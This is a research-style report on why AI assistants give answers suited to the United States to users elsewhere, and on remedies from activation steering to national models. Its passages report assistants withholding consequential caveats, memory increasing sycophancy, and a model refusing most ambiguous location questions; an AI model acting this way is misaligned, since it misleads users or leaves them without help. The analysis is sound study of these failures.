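| Chance that the guess is right | Silent guess | Stated guess | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 7 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
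| 90% | 12 minutes | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 40% | 72 minutes | 13 seconds | 10 seconds |

Stating the guess is best when one country is much more likely than the others, as with Rochester. With these figures, asking becomes better when the chance of guessing correctly falls below 55%, as with the Giants. A silent guess is the worst choice in two of the three rows and worse than a stated guess in all of them. It becomes acceptable only when little is at stake. If an undetected mistake wasted 30 seconds of the user's time instead of two hours, silent and stated guesses would be equally good at a 90% chance of guessing correctly.

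The calculation assumes that users read the label, and some won't. Even so, it weakens the claim that ambiguity excuses the assistant. The assistant can't be blamed for not knowing the country when the question is ambiguous, but that is a poor reason to answer as if there were only one.

### Unequal quality of service

A New Zealander and an American may pay the same subscription and get advice of different quality. To call this unfair, someone only has to show that the service works worse for one group, not that the model had the right answer or that the developer caused the problem. The description also fits how large companies usually think about such differences. If a phone company has poor coverage in one valley, people there complain about the coverage and don't accuse the company of having the wrong aims.

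Equality alone is an incomplete standard, though. A developer could close the gap by making assistants equally unreliable for Americans, which would help no one in New Zealand. The New Zealander lacks a correct answer, and would lack one even if no American had ever used the product.

Alignment can produce unfair results even when it achieves its stated goal. Suppose a developer trains a model to get the highest average rating from French-speaking users, 90% of whom live in France, and the model has no other information about them. Answers that suit France will earn the highest average, so training will reward them. Users in Switzerland will get wrong answers because the training worked, and the average rating will hardly show it. Whether this is misalignment depends on whether the model's task was to serve the average user or each user. Most people who open an assistant would expect it to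 serve each user.

### Bias as an intrinsic feature

Kerche and colleagues conclude from their comparisons of places that bias is "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI". They trace it to a long history of uneven data as well as to design choices.

There is a good argument against calling this an alignment failure. People in rich countries have written, printed and digitised far more than people elsewhere, and a model trained on that record will reflect the imbalance. Correcting it requires somebody to decide how places ought to appear, and that person also has a point of view. There is no neutral ranking of the world's bread, for example. Calling the present ranking an alignment failure suggests that a properly aligned one is available, and may encourage people to trust the next version more than they should.

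The argument is much stronger for bread than for emergency numbers. New Zealand's emergency number is 111 from any point of view, and the Portuguese test shows that a single instruction can remove most errors of a similar kind. Developers may be able to correct a particular bias even if no model will ever be free of bias. Kerche and colleagues mapped the answers of one small model and did not try to change it, so their evidence doesn't show whether the fault is permanent or only persistent. They also include design choices among the causes, and developers can alter those.

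Even if the flaw comes with the method, it doesn't follow that the assistant is serving its users. The flaw can still count as a failure when a company uses the method for a task that the flaw spoils. In that case, the right response might be for assistants to decline to rank places by the quality of their bread or the intelligence of their people.

### Different faults, different verdicts

The four ways a local answer can go wrong do not all meet the five premises.

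| What goes wrong | Failure to try to do what the user wants? | Breach of OpenAI's published standard? |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks local knowledge | No | Only if it hides its uncertainty |
| The assistant assumes the wrong country | Yes, if it had a clear clue | Yes, if the assumption matters and it doesn't state it |
| It searches foreign sources | Yes, if the search changes the request | Partly outside the standard |
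| It prefers the firm with the most written about it | Only if it had better information about the user's needs | Probably not, if it states the basis |

A model that has never learned which grocers deliver to Lasnamäe, in Tallinn, does not meet the third premise, so its error is a matter of capability. It can still breach the standard if it invents a shop instead of admitting that it doesn't know. OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer below a hedged wrong one, and both below no answer. It also wants an assistant to look for more information, hedge or admit that it can't be sure when it lacks confidence.

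Assuming the wrong country is the strongest case for calling this an alignment failure. Models can often give the right answer, as the Portuguese test shows, and a question written in Portuguese or Turkish offers a clue to the user's country. The case is much weaker when a New Zealander writes in English and shares no location, because the question is ambiguous and the only clear fault is not stating which country the model assumed.

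Whether searching outside the user's language or market is an alignment failure depends on why the assistant did it. Searching in English for a medical fact is often the best way to serve a user who asked in Korean. When Rudzki asked for the best cosmetics brands, ChatGPT searched for top *global* brands, which was a small but real departure from the request. OpenAI notes that its standard describes the model and not the whole product, so a model could write a perfect Estonian query and get bad results from the search provider's poor Estonian index without breaching the standard.

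Popularity bias is the hardest to classify, because a well-known firm is often a sensible recommendation. One of OpenAI's examples of a good reply lists estate agents in Plano, Texas, "who seem to have the most online presence". The example comes from a passage on privacy and isn't advice on how to rank firms, but it suggests that OpenAI finds it acceptable to choose firms by prominence if the assistant tells the user, who can then give the list less weight.

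The case for misalignment is stronger when the model has relevant facts about the products and still gives a famous name too much weight. In Chu and Hou's experiment, Claude usually chose the well-known brand even when the unknown one was rated a tenth of a star higher. That advantage is small, so the choice may reflect caution. It would be harder to defend an assistant that recommended a platform despite having information that it didn't deliver to the user's address. Parikh suspects that models' brand preferences pass from one model to another through the judging of answers. If so, that is troubling because the preferences reflect neither what users want nor anything the developer intended.

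### Whether an unstated default is dishonest

Honesty is a separate matter, because an assistant can be honest and wrong, or give a useful answer in a misleading way. OpenAI defines lying as making intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Both require intent. A model that produces "911" because that number usually follows a question about whom to call in an emergency has probably not withheld anything on purpose, so it would be a mistake to call it a liar.

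However, OpenAI's standard of honesty requires more than not lying. The assistant should also be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, including "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". An Estonian saver who reads that insurance covers deposits up to $250,000 would find it both surprising and consequential to learn that the figure applies only to American banks. An assistant that leaves this out has not been forthright, whether or not it intended to mislead. By this standard, many of the answers that Ceron and colleagues found presenting American rules as universal fall short on honesty as well as accuracy.

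Assistants have to choose which assumptions to state, because every answer rests on some and listing them all would make it unbearable to read. Even a cake recipe assumes an oven and an altitude. A recipe for pancakes can usually leave out the country, but an answer about deposits or medicines should state it, because a different country would change the answer and the user can't see which one the assistant used.

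An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. A reader of the two English answers from Tallinn would naturally conclude that the global products handled the Estonian rules ChatGPT had just described. If ChatGPT had no evidence of that, it should have added a warning.

The judgement would be more severe if a model's reasoning showed that it had recognised the user's country was uncertain, assumed the United States for convenience and left this out of the reply. That would be close to deliberate withholding. None of the studies of default countries described so far checked the models' reasoning for this.

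Anthropic promises to be open about the ways Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. If a company that makes such a promise finds in its own tests that its assistant strongly defaults to American recommendations, it ought to publish the result, because users in New Zealand can't easily discover this for themselves.

### Evidence that would change the verdict

The most useful experiment would ask one model the same questions with no clue about the country, with an indirect clue such as a local dish or a connection to Tallinn, and with the country stated. If the model did well only when the country was stated, even though the indirect clues were clear, that would support calling the problem an alignment failure. If it did badly in all three conditions, the problem would be a lack of knowledge. The questions should ask for recommendations as well as facts, and they should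 all be in the same language so that a switch from English to Estonian can't explain the difference.

Researchers could also check how a model internally represents the user. If it represents the user as being in Estonia while it writes an American answer, that would be strong evidence that it isn't using what it has inferred, and would make the honesty problem more serious. If it represents the user as American, it has misread the situation, and "capability gap" would be the better description.

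Repeating a fixed test such as LocQA on each new generation of models would also test the view that progress will solve the problem. The view would gain support if the US bias fell steadily towards zero without special training, and lose it if the bias stayed level or rose while the models' other errors declined.

The case for putting the responsibility on users would be stronger if most people noticed when an answer was for the wrong country and corrected it in a few seconds. A study could show people in New Zealand a mix of unlabeled local and American answers and ask which ones they would act on. If they were as willing to act on the American answers as on the local ones, it would be unreasonable to expect them to clarify.

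To support the fairness description over the others, researchers would need to find that recommendations still differ in quality between countries when every user states where they live and the models know each place about equally well. At present, differences in knowledge and in defaults could explain much of the gap.

Kerche and colleagues' thesis would gain support if attempts to correct the bias kept failing, for instance if training a model to treat New Zealand properly made it worse for Ireland or replaced American defaults with British ones. It would lose support if a developer removed a measured bias and the improvement lasted through later versions without new distortions elsewhere. An experiment could also clarify the developer's share of responsibility. If two copies of a model were tuned identically, except that one had American raters and the other had raters from many countries,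 any difference in their default countries would come from the developer's choice of raters.

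## Remedies at the moment of the question

Users and developers can improve local answers without retraining the model, by changing the information it works from or adjusting its internal state as it writes. The table shows which faults each remedy can address. Only a search can make up for missing local knowledge, and none of the remedies adds that knowledge to the model.

| Remedy | Missing local knowledge | Wrong country | Foreign sources | Popularity bias |
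|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the country | No, but may help recall | Yes | Often | No |
| Steering the model's internal state | No, but may help recall | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Passing on location or memories | No | Yes | Often | Only if the memories include the user's needs |
| Asking the user a question | No | Yes | Indirectly | Only if it asks about the user's needs |
| Searching local sources | Yes, where pages exist | Partly | Yes | No |

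### Stating the country

A model calculates each next word from all the text in the conversation, so "I live in Tallinn" can affect every word of the answer. Adding that sentence raises the probability of Estonia in the earlier sum for Selver to nearly 1. It may also help the model recall names, because the question then shares more words with the training text about Estonian shops.

A single local word can have much the same effect, probably because it appeared mostly in text about one place. The word doesn't have to relate to the question, since Veselovsky and colleagues picked theirs at random. But a word like "Lasnamäe", which points to Tallinn, is a better clue than "euros", which fits many countries.

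Stating the country can make open-ended writing less varied and more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models from 2024 prompts for 24 short stories, with and without the country. They collected 30 versions of each and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For Gemma 2 27B, an open model, the average similarity rose from 0.333 to 0.359 when the country was stated. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance. A language model that compared the stories also rated those with a stated country as more stereotyped.

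Some of the added similarity is harmless. Stories set in Turkey will naturally share names and places, and a list of Tallinn grocers should be much the same each time. Similarity is more of a problem for gifts, menus and weekend trips, where a user who mentions Estonia may get the same suggestions as a tourist. Describing the occasion and the people involved might help, though the study did not test this.

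### Steering the model from inside

Steering tries to get the answers a model would give if the country were stated, without stating it. As a model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers, its internal state, through a series of layers. Veselovsky and colleagues first looked for the layers where the country affects the answer by copying the internal state from a question with local context into a run of the same question without that context. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the copied state produced the local answer mainly between layers 23 and 30.

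They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", recorded the internal state at the end of each prompt, and calculated

direction = average state with the country − average state without it

Much of what the prompts have in common cancels out, leaving a direction that roughly represents "answer for Turkey". While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of it at one layer:

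new state = old state + α × direction

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushed answers towards the United States. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer over an American one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Country | No country stated | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 86% |
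| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 91% |

Steering produced between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement that stating the country did. But the steered stories were more varied than those with a stated country, and the judging model rated them less stereotyped.

A direction calculated from English prompts also worked on questions in other languages, and one calculated from questions about first names improved answers about cities. Even an average of the other countries' directions raised Turkey's score to 68%. The model may therefore have a general representation of which place goes with a language. That would help an Estonian speaker in Tallinn, but it could push answers for the city's Russian speakers towards Russia.

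The experiment used a small open model from 2024, and nobody from the countries concerned judged the stories. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a newer method on similarly small models. The method splits a model's internal state into features that people can often interpret, then builds each country's direction from the features most typical of that country. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, for example, share a feature for olives and olive oil.

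Two language models compared the steered texts with texts from prompts that stated the country. With Gemma 2 9B, the steered text was more faithful to the country in 48% of comparisons, less faithful in 24%, and tied in the rest. It also mentioned rarer things more often. However, the researchers had chosen the steering strength for each country partly by whether it beat stating the country, which favours steering. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone did worse than stating the country, but doing both did better than only stating it.

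Small countries may benefit least. Khanuja and colleagues started with statements about more than 240 countries and regions, but only 22 had enough material, and Estonia, Honduras and New Zealand were not among them. If developers calculate directions from language data alone, countries that share a language, such as Honduras and Spain, would also get the same direction. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) states that its method cannot capture regional differences within a language.

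Steering requires access to the model's internal state, so users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't apply it. Developers could apply it, and *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) gives some reason to think the side effects would be manageable. In the deeper layers, where steering towards local answers worked best, the direction used for steering was nearly independent of a direction that helps models use what they learned in English.

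### Location from the app

Few people will type their country every time, but an app can supply it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may estimate a user's general location from their internet connection and add it to its searches, so a request for good restaurants nearby can become "top restaurants San Francisco". Since March 2026, users have also been able to share their device's location (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results*, 2026).

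Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, tested how much it helps to give an assistant a location. In October 2026 they put 300 English questions, none of which named a place, to small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini through the interfaces developers use to build apps. For ChatGPT they declared one of 19 cities as the location, as an app might. Fifteen of the cities were in the United States, and the others were London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin.

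When asked for something nearby, ChatGPT put the declared place into all its searches. In the four cities outside the United States, 92% of these answers cited a source from the right country, compared with 77% of answers to questions about matters such as prices and laws. The recommended firms also changed with the declared place. Two identical requests for something nearby shared 23% of the recommended names, while requests from different places shared 4%.

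These results are encouraging for New Zealanders because they show that a question in English can bring up local sources if the assistant knows where the user is. Dublin is the closest of the four cities to a small market, but its results are combined with those of the other three. None of the cities is in a country with a small national language and little English text about its shops, so the results may not hold for Tallinn.

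A declared location made almost no difference to questions such as "best robot vacuum". That makes sense if the same models are on sale everywhere, but an Irish buyer may need a different shop, plug or guarantee from an American one. The weak effect of location may also help explain why Żatuchin's English answers from Tallinn recommended no Estonian accounting software. If ChatGPT treats accounting software as the same everywhere, the user's location will not change the list. Asking for software that handles Estonian VAT might work better than just mentioning Estonia.

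The assistants also differ in which location they use.

| Assistant | Location it uses | Location it ignored in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, through the developers' interface | The city the app declares | The internet connection |
| Gemini, through the developers' interface | The country of the internet connection | The coordinates the app declares |
| ChatGPT's own website and apps | The connection, the device if the user allows it, and saved memories | Not tested |

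Gemini answers some everyday questions well by using the location of the user's internet connection. When asked which store has the cheapest groceries, it named Coles and Woolworths over an Australian connection and Tesco over a British one. But it gave similar answers in New York and Los Angeles, so it would probably also give similar answers in Bilbao and Madrid, even though their income tax rules differ.

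An Estonian firm that builds an assistant on OpenAI's models therefore has to specify its customers' location. Chen and Koudas found that when no location was given, ChatGPT's sources resembled those for American cities. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, describes the likely cause. When a developer switched on the search tool without giving a location, the software set the country to the United States.

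A correct location is also of limited use if the services connected to the assistant don't cover the user's market. ChatGPT can show available tables from three reservation services, but its Resy connection covers only the United States, and its Yelp connection only the United States and Canada. A restaurant in Tallinn has to use the third service, OpenTable, for its tables to appear.

### Memories, privacy and people who move

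ChatGPT can also use saved memories when it writes searches. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, it may search for vegan restaurants there. A New Zealander could therefore state their country once instead of in every conversation.

An assistant's memories of a user go out of date. *EvoMemState* (2026), a paper on memory for personal assistants, gives the example of a user who once enjoyed hiking, later preferred beaches and now has an injured knee. An assistant that retrieves only the oldest memory will recommend a hiking trip. Similarly, someone who has moved from Tallinn to Toronto may keep getting recommendations for Estonian shops because the assistant remembers an old conversation.

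Travellers, such as the New Zealander in Spain asking about tax at home, have the opposite problem, because their current location can override the place they are asking about. Chen and Koudas found that most of Gemini's sources changed when the connection came from a different country, even for questions that did not depend on place. OpenAI acknowledges that a VPN that routes traffic through another country can cause the same error for someone who never left home.

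Stored information can also affect answers to which it is irrelevant. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants with memory retrieved irrelevant memories and gave them too much weight. Memory can also increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the failure rate on sycophancy tests rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Remembering the user's country seems worth the risk, but remembering every opinion the user gives about shops may make it harder to get an independent recommendation.

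Sharing a location also reduces the user's privacy. OpenAI does not give search providers the user's internet address or account details, but it may share the general location with them. It may also share location with companies that supply business listings or weather reports. It keeps no separate record of the precise location, but nearby places named in an answer remain in the chat history, and the name of a village pharmacy can reveal where someone was. Typing "Estonia" reveals much less and is enough for a question about tax or banks, though a question about grocery delivery needs at least a district.

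### When the assistant should ask

Given the earlier comparison of drawbacks, asking users where they live is worthwhile when the assistant has little chance of guessing the country correctly, for example when a saved memory suggests Tallinn but the connection suggests Toronto. The question would only annoy someone who writes in Estonian over an Estonian connection.

In 2024, when Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o about cities without naming the country, it refused to answer 64% of the questions. This caution avoided a wrong assumption, but it would leave a user to work out what was missing. The model refused somewhat less often when the language offered a clue to the country.

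Other models of that generation had the opposite fault and rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten of them on trivia questions, including some whose answers depended on an unstated country. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. When asked only to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant passages to read, so users may be less likely to discover a wrong assumption about their country when an assistant uses live search.

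More recent models readily ask for the user's location if the wording of the question draws attention to it. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT about something nearby, it responded to 63% of the questions by asking for a city or ZIP code (a US term) if no location had been declared, compared with 4% if one had. The answer to "Which bank is best?" depends just as much on the country, but nothing in the wording draws attention to location.

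Telling a model to ask clarifying questions more often can make conversations worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 different instructions for answering a simulated user's ambiguous questions. The table gives averages per conversation for trivia questions.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns | Conversations with no wrong assumption or needless question |
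|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 24.6% |
| Detailed guidance on when and what to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 39.5% |

Dutta and colleagues developed the detailed guidance by looking for recurring mistakes in a random sample of conversations. It gave the best balance, but most conversations still had at least one fault. The simulated users wanted each possible meaning equally often, whereas real users usually want the most common one. The average user would therefore meet fewer wrong assumptions than the table shows, but a user in a small country might not.

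Even good clarifying questions can lead users to check recommendations less carefully. In an experiment with 180 people reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an assistant recommended products, trips and homes, either straight away or after asking two questions about the user's preferences. Some recommendations broke a requirement the user had stated, such as having a lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the other group accepted 39%.

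People were especially likely to miss an error on a subject the assistant had asked about. A user who has just given an assistant their address may therefore assume that every grocer on the list delivers there. The assistant should check that a shop delivers to the address before recommending it, or say that it hasn't checked.

### Directing the search to local sources

A user can also tell the assistant where to look. An English speaker in Tallinn could ask it to search in Estonian, use Estonian websites and answer in English. OpenAI recommends asking ChatGPT to search again with a specific source or location if a result looks wrong. Naming the place in the query also made a difference in Chen and Koudas's test, where ChatGPT's sources then differed about twice as much between places as when the query left the place out.

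Models are modestly less accurate when they read pages in other languages. Kerche and colleagues describe an experiment in which models answered 57.6% of questions about recent news correctly from documents in several languages, and 61.6% after the documents had been translated into English. For a shop that appears only on Estonian pages, searching in English would probably reduce accuracy much more.

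However, local searches are limited by how many local pages exist. When Kerche and colleagues set both the location and the language to match the user's country, only Brazil and Argentina got more than half their news from domestic outlets on every system. The domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered in the country. Perplexity did not seem to adjust its results to the location at all, although the models tested are now old.

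Business registers could supply some of the missing information, because they list firms whether or not anyone has written about them. An assistant could use a register to confirm that a village mechanic's company exists and hasn't closed, which would catch some invented and outdated recommendations. A register won't show whether the mechanic is any good or whether a grocer delivers to Lasnamäe, so the assistant would still need the firm's own page or a phone call. None of the product tests here directed an assistant to a register. An earlier experiment that gave models a purpose-built collection of cultural knowledge had mixed results.

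An assistant that finds more local firms may still rank them below famous ones. To counter this popularity bias, the user can state specific requirements, such as "delivers to my address, costs under €85 a week and accepts returns". In Chu and Hou's skincare experiment, clear advantages usually outweighed a famous name when the model had the relevant facts, so the user should also ask the assistant to look up each shop's delivery area and prices before ranking them.

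## Local training data, national models and localised assistants

Telling an assistant where the user lives doesn't help if the model has never learned about the place. A developer can add that knowledge by training an existing model on more local text. Some national and regional teams have built their own models, and OpenAI has begun to adapt ChatGPT to individual countries.

### The Basque experiment

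Etxaniz and colleagues used their Basque trivia test to measure what continued pretraining adds to a model's local knowledge. They compared three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with Latxa, which Etxaniz and others had made by training Llama 2 further on Basque text. The results date from 2024 and the models are obsolete, but each Latxa model started from the Llama 2 model of the same size, so the Basque training accounts for the differences. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the test was in English, where guessing would score 33.3%.

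| Model | Local questions, before | Local questions, after | Global questions, before | Global questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.5% | 47.7% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.6% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% | 73.6% |

Corrected for guessing, the largest model's score on local questions rose from about 24% to 44% after the extra training. The smallest model lost more on global questions than it gained on local ones. Developers can limit such losses by mixing other material into the new training text, as the Estonian project EstLLM did.

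Testing in English makes the local gain more convincing. If the questions had been in Basque, the models might have improved simply because they understood them better. Training on Basque is unlikely to improve a model's English, so the models must have learned facts from Basque pages and used them in English. A foreigner in Bilbao who can't read Basque could therefore benefit from Basque text. The transfer was incomplete, though. After the training, the models answered local questions best in Basque and global questions best in English.

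The training text included all the public Basque text that met a minimum standard of quality, and the largest part was news. Nobody chose it with the trivia in mind. This kind of training would help a model learn names that appear in the news, but probably not a grocer's delivery area.

The newer Basque model that Sainz and colleagues described in 2025 scored between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the local questions. So a university group working on one small language roughly matched the leading assistants of late 2024 on local facts, though assistants have improved a great deal since.

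### Models adapted to one language

Zhang and colleagues tested five small models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. In the table, a positive LocalGap again means that a model gave better local answers in the local language than in English. The KnowledgeGap adjusts that difference for the model's command of each language. The last column compares the KnowledgeGap with the average for general models in the same language.

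| Model | Language | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap | Difference from general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B | Greek | +0.39 | +0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B | Greek | +0.48 | +0.94 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | Polish | +0.75 | +1.16 | +0.40 |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.14 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B | Arabic | +0.31 | +0.54 | −0.16 |

All five models answered local questions better in the local language than in English. The average LocalGap was +0.41, so a model that got 60% of these questions right in English would get about 69% right in the local language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation added local knowledge in Greek and Polish, but in Persian and Arabic it mainly improved command of the language.

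The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because both gaps are measured against the same model's performance in English. Training on Greek could widen the KnowledgeGap by making the model worse at questions about Greece in English, even if it learned nothing new about the country. The Basque results are better evidence because they show actual scores before and after the training.

Models from China and the United Arab Emirates had a much larger KnowledgeGap in Chinese and Arabic than models from elsewhere (by 0.70 and 0.60 respectively), but two models built for Europe as a whole had no such advantage in French, Polish, Dutch and Greek. Training on many languages may limit how much a model learns about any one country, although two models are too few to settle the matter.

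### Sharing facts without erasing differences

Developers usually want a model to give the same answer in every language, so that a fact it learned in English is also available in Korean. This suits facts such as the percentage of water in the human body, but the correct emergency number depends on the user's country. To help a model share facts across languages, developers can train it to produce similar internal states for sentences with the same meaning. Researchers call this cross-lingual alignment, which is unrelated to the use of "alignment" for whether an assistant serves its user.

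In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou measured the side effects of four methods of this kind. They applied them to Gemma 12B, an open Google model, and tested it in six languages on two sets of questions. The first set had the same answers everywhere. The second came from BLEnD, the test of everyday culture, with country names removed so that the model had to infer the country from the language.

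Every method improved the average score on the shared questions and lowered it on the local ones. Training the model to prefer replies in the language of the question caused the largest local loss, 3.4 percentage points, and a gain of 1.9 points on the shared questions. Training on 6,000 requests and responses translated from English lowered the local score least, but raised the shared score by only 0.9 points. All three methods that involved training also made the models more likely to choose a British or American answer when one was available.

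Much of the local information was still in the models. Steering one of them towards local answers raised its local score from 46.9% to 48.1%. But steering never reduced the trained models' preference for British and American answers to the original model's level, so avoiding the loss during training is better than repairing it later. The test counts only one country as correct for each language, so a model that gave a Mexican answer in Spanish would lose points because the researchers had chosen Spain.

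The Basque gains and these losses are compatible because they involve different kinds of question. A pelota champion's birthplace is the same whatever language the user writes in, so sharing that fact across languages can only help. But the best bank depends on where the user lives, and a model that treats a question in Estonian as a translation of the English one will tend to give the answer for an American user.

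National models can also learn foreign assumptions. *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024) describes a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on Lithuanian web pages. Its developers then turned it into an assistant using Alpaca, a collection of English requests and responses that they had translated with ChatGPT. Translated examples about taxes or shopping can teach a model to write good Lithuanian while still making American assumptions. A national model therefore needs local examples in instruction tuning as well as local text in pretraining.

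### TildeOpen

The Latvian language technology company Tilde built its model from scratch. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 30 billion parameters and which anyone can download. It covers 34 European languages, including Estonian and Icelandic but not Basque or Luxembourgish.

The developers used about 2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They repeated text in small languages up to two and a half times.

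| Language | Different tokens available (billions) | Tokens used in training (billions) | Share of all training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 | 397.4 | 19.9% |
| Estonian | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.3% |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 22.9 | 1.1% |
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 3.9 | 0.2% |

Estonian's share of the training text is roughly eleven times its share of crawled web pages. The order of the text also favoured small languages. The model trained on equal amounts of each language in the first 7.5% and last 25% of training, and on amounts closer to the languages' natural proportions in between.

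Most models split words in small languages into more tokens than English words, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Bergmanis and colleagues adjusted the splitting until the same content took a similar number of tokens in 17 languages, including Estonian. The figures for Icelandic show that the 34 languages are not all equally represented, although Tilde's chief executive, Artūrs Vasiļevskis, says they are in The Recursive's *AI Shouldn’t Be English-Centric*.

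The training took about 1.5 million processor-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, or nearly 12 weeks with all 768 processors running. At an assumed price of €2 per processor-hour, the computing would cost €3 million. That would be more than €3 for every speaker of Estonian if Estonia had paid for it alone, but the cost is low when shared among 34 languages. The estimate excludes salaries and failed attempts, although the team had only ten people, according to The Recursive.

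For this money, Tilde got TildeOpen, a model that writes well in small languages. Professional editors marked fewer than one error per 100 words in its Latvian text, compared with about three for EuroLLM, another European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. In Estonian it made a little over half as many errors as EuroLLM and less than a third as many as Gemma 2. The samples were small (about 3,200 words of Estonian from TildeOpen), but the differences are large.

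Tilde released TildeOpen as a base model, without general instruction tuning, for companies, universities and public bodies to adapt. Someone in Tallinn therefore can't use it directly as an assistant to find a grocer. Its effect on recommendations will depend on what those organisations build with it.

### Keeping up with the leading assistants

TildeOpen produces good Estonian, but it scored lower than Gemma 2, a model of similar size from 2024, on two tests of knowledge. On a general knowledge test translated from American material, TildeOpen scored 59.9% and Gemma 2 scored 69.3%. On questions from European school exams in their original languages, the scores were 66.6% and 71.2%. TildeOpen's balanced training may explain why the gap was half as wide on the European material. The models behind today's assistants are far stronger than Gemma 2.

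TildeOpen comes closer on narrow tasks. After training for translation, it scored 0.834 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.842 for GPT-4.1. Vasiļevskis claims that it outperformed GPT-4.1 on culture-specific translations between languages other than English. In Bergmanis and colleagues' averages, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher when translating from each of the six source languages, though they estimate that it is about 60 times as large as TildeOpen.

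A national team also has to repeat its work when a better base model appears. The Basque team, for example, would have to train the new model on its Basque text too. The local advantage may last only until the next generation of commercial assistants. Continued pretraining, the Basque approach, is easier to repeat than training from scratch, so it better suits a community with little money.

A leading assistant that searches in Estonian will probably give better everyday recommendations than a small Estonian model without search, because delivery areas and opening hours change faster than anyone retrains a model. A national model makes more sense as a component of other services. A ministry could run it on its own computers to answer questions from official documents, or a group of shops could connect it to their stock lists. It also gives the country a fallback if a foreign company neglects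 the country's language or withdraws a service.

### Opening a national corpus

A country can offer its text to companies that already have users instead of building its own model. The Institute of the Estonian Language manages a national corpus, a large collection of digital texts in Estonian. Eesti Elu's *Language Sovereignty in an Age of Technological Colonialism* describes the government's attempt to offer it to developers of large models. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, argued that this would help models understand Estonia's cultural context as well as its language.

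The ministry's press release first said that Meta would be the second company to receive access. The prime minister and the culture minister objected to giving such companies the country's media archives lightly and for free, and the ministry changed the text to say that Meta was interested. Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, said the state had been trying since 2020 to persuade the major developers to use the corpus, "so far, without success".

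Newspapers paid for much of the writing in the Estonian corpus, and an assistant that answers from it may take their readers. But Estonia has little bargaining power. If it asks a high price, a company can leave the corpus out and lose very little, while Estonians keep getting worse answers. One compromise would be to charge for the archives of newspapers that want payment and release the rest, including official texts, for free.

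A corpus would also improve grammar more than recommendations. The AI entrepreneur Indrek Seppo warns that unless AI models have access to Estonia's wider cultural heritage, children may speak Estonian with an assistant that has "an American mindset". Han, Agrawal and Briakou's results give this concern some support, since training that improved shared knowledge pushed models towards British and American answers. For shopping, a regularly updated public list of firms and the areas they serve might help more than another million news articles.

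### Localised versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI argues that few countries can develop a frontier model and that most would do better to adapt one. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets limits on such adaptation. In services OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localisation may affect language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the reply must state what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

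This policy is easier to apply to facts than to recommendations. If a localised assistant gives 112 as the emergency number in Estonia, it has selected the fact that applies. If it ranks the Estonian retailer Selver above a foreign platform, it is less clear whether it has changed the balance of facts or just answered the question properly. The policy doesn't address whether a government could ask for domestic firms to be ranked first. A sensible rule would allow the assistant to use the user's location, language and needs, but not a general instruction to favour firms of one nationality.

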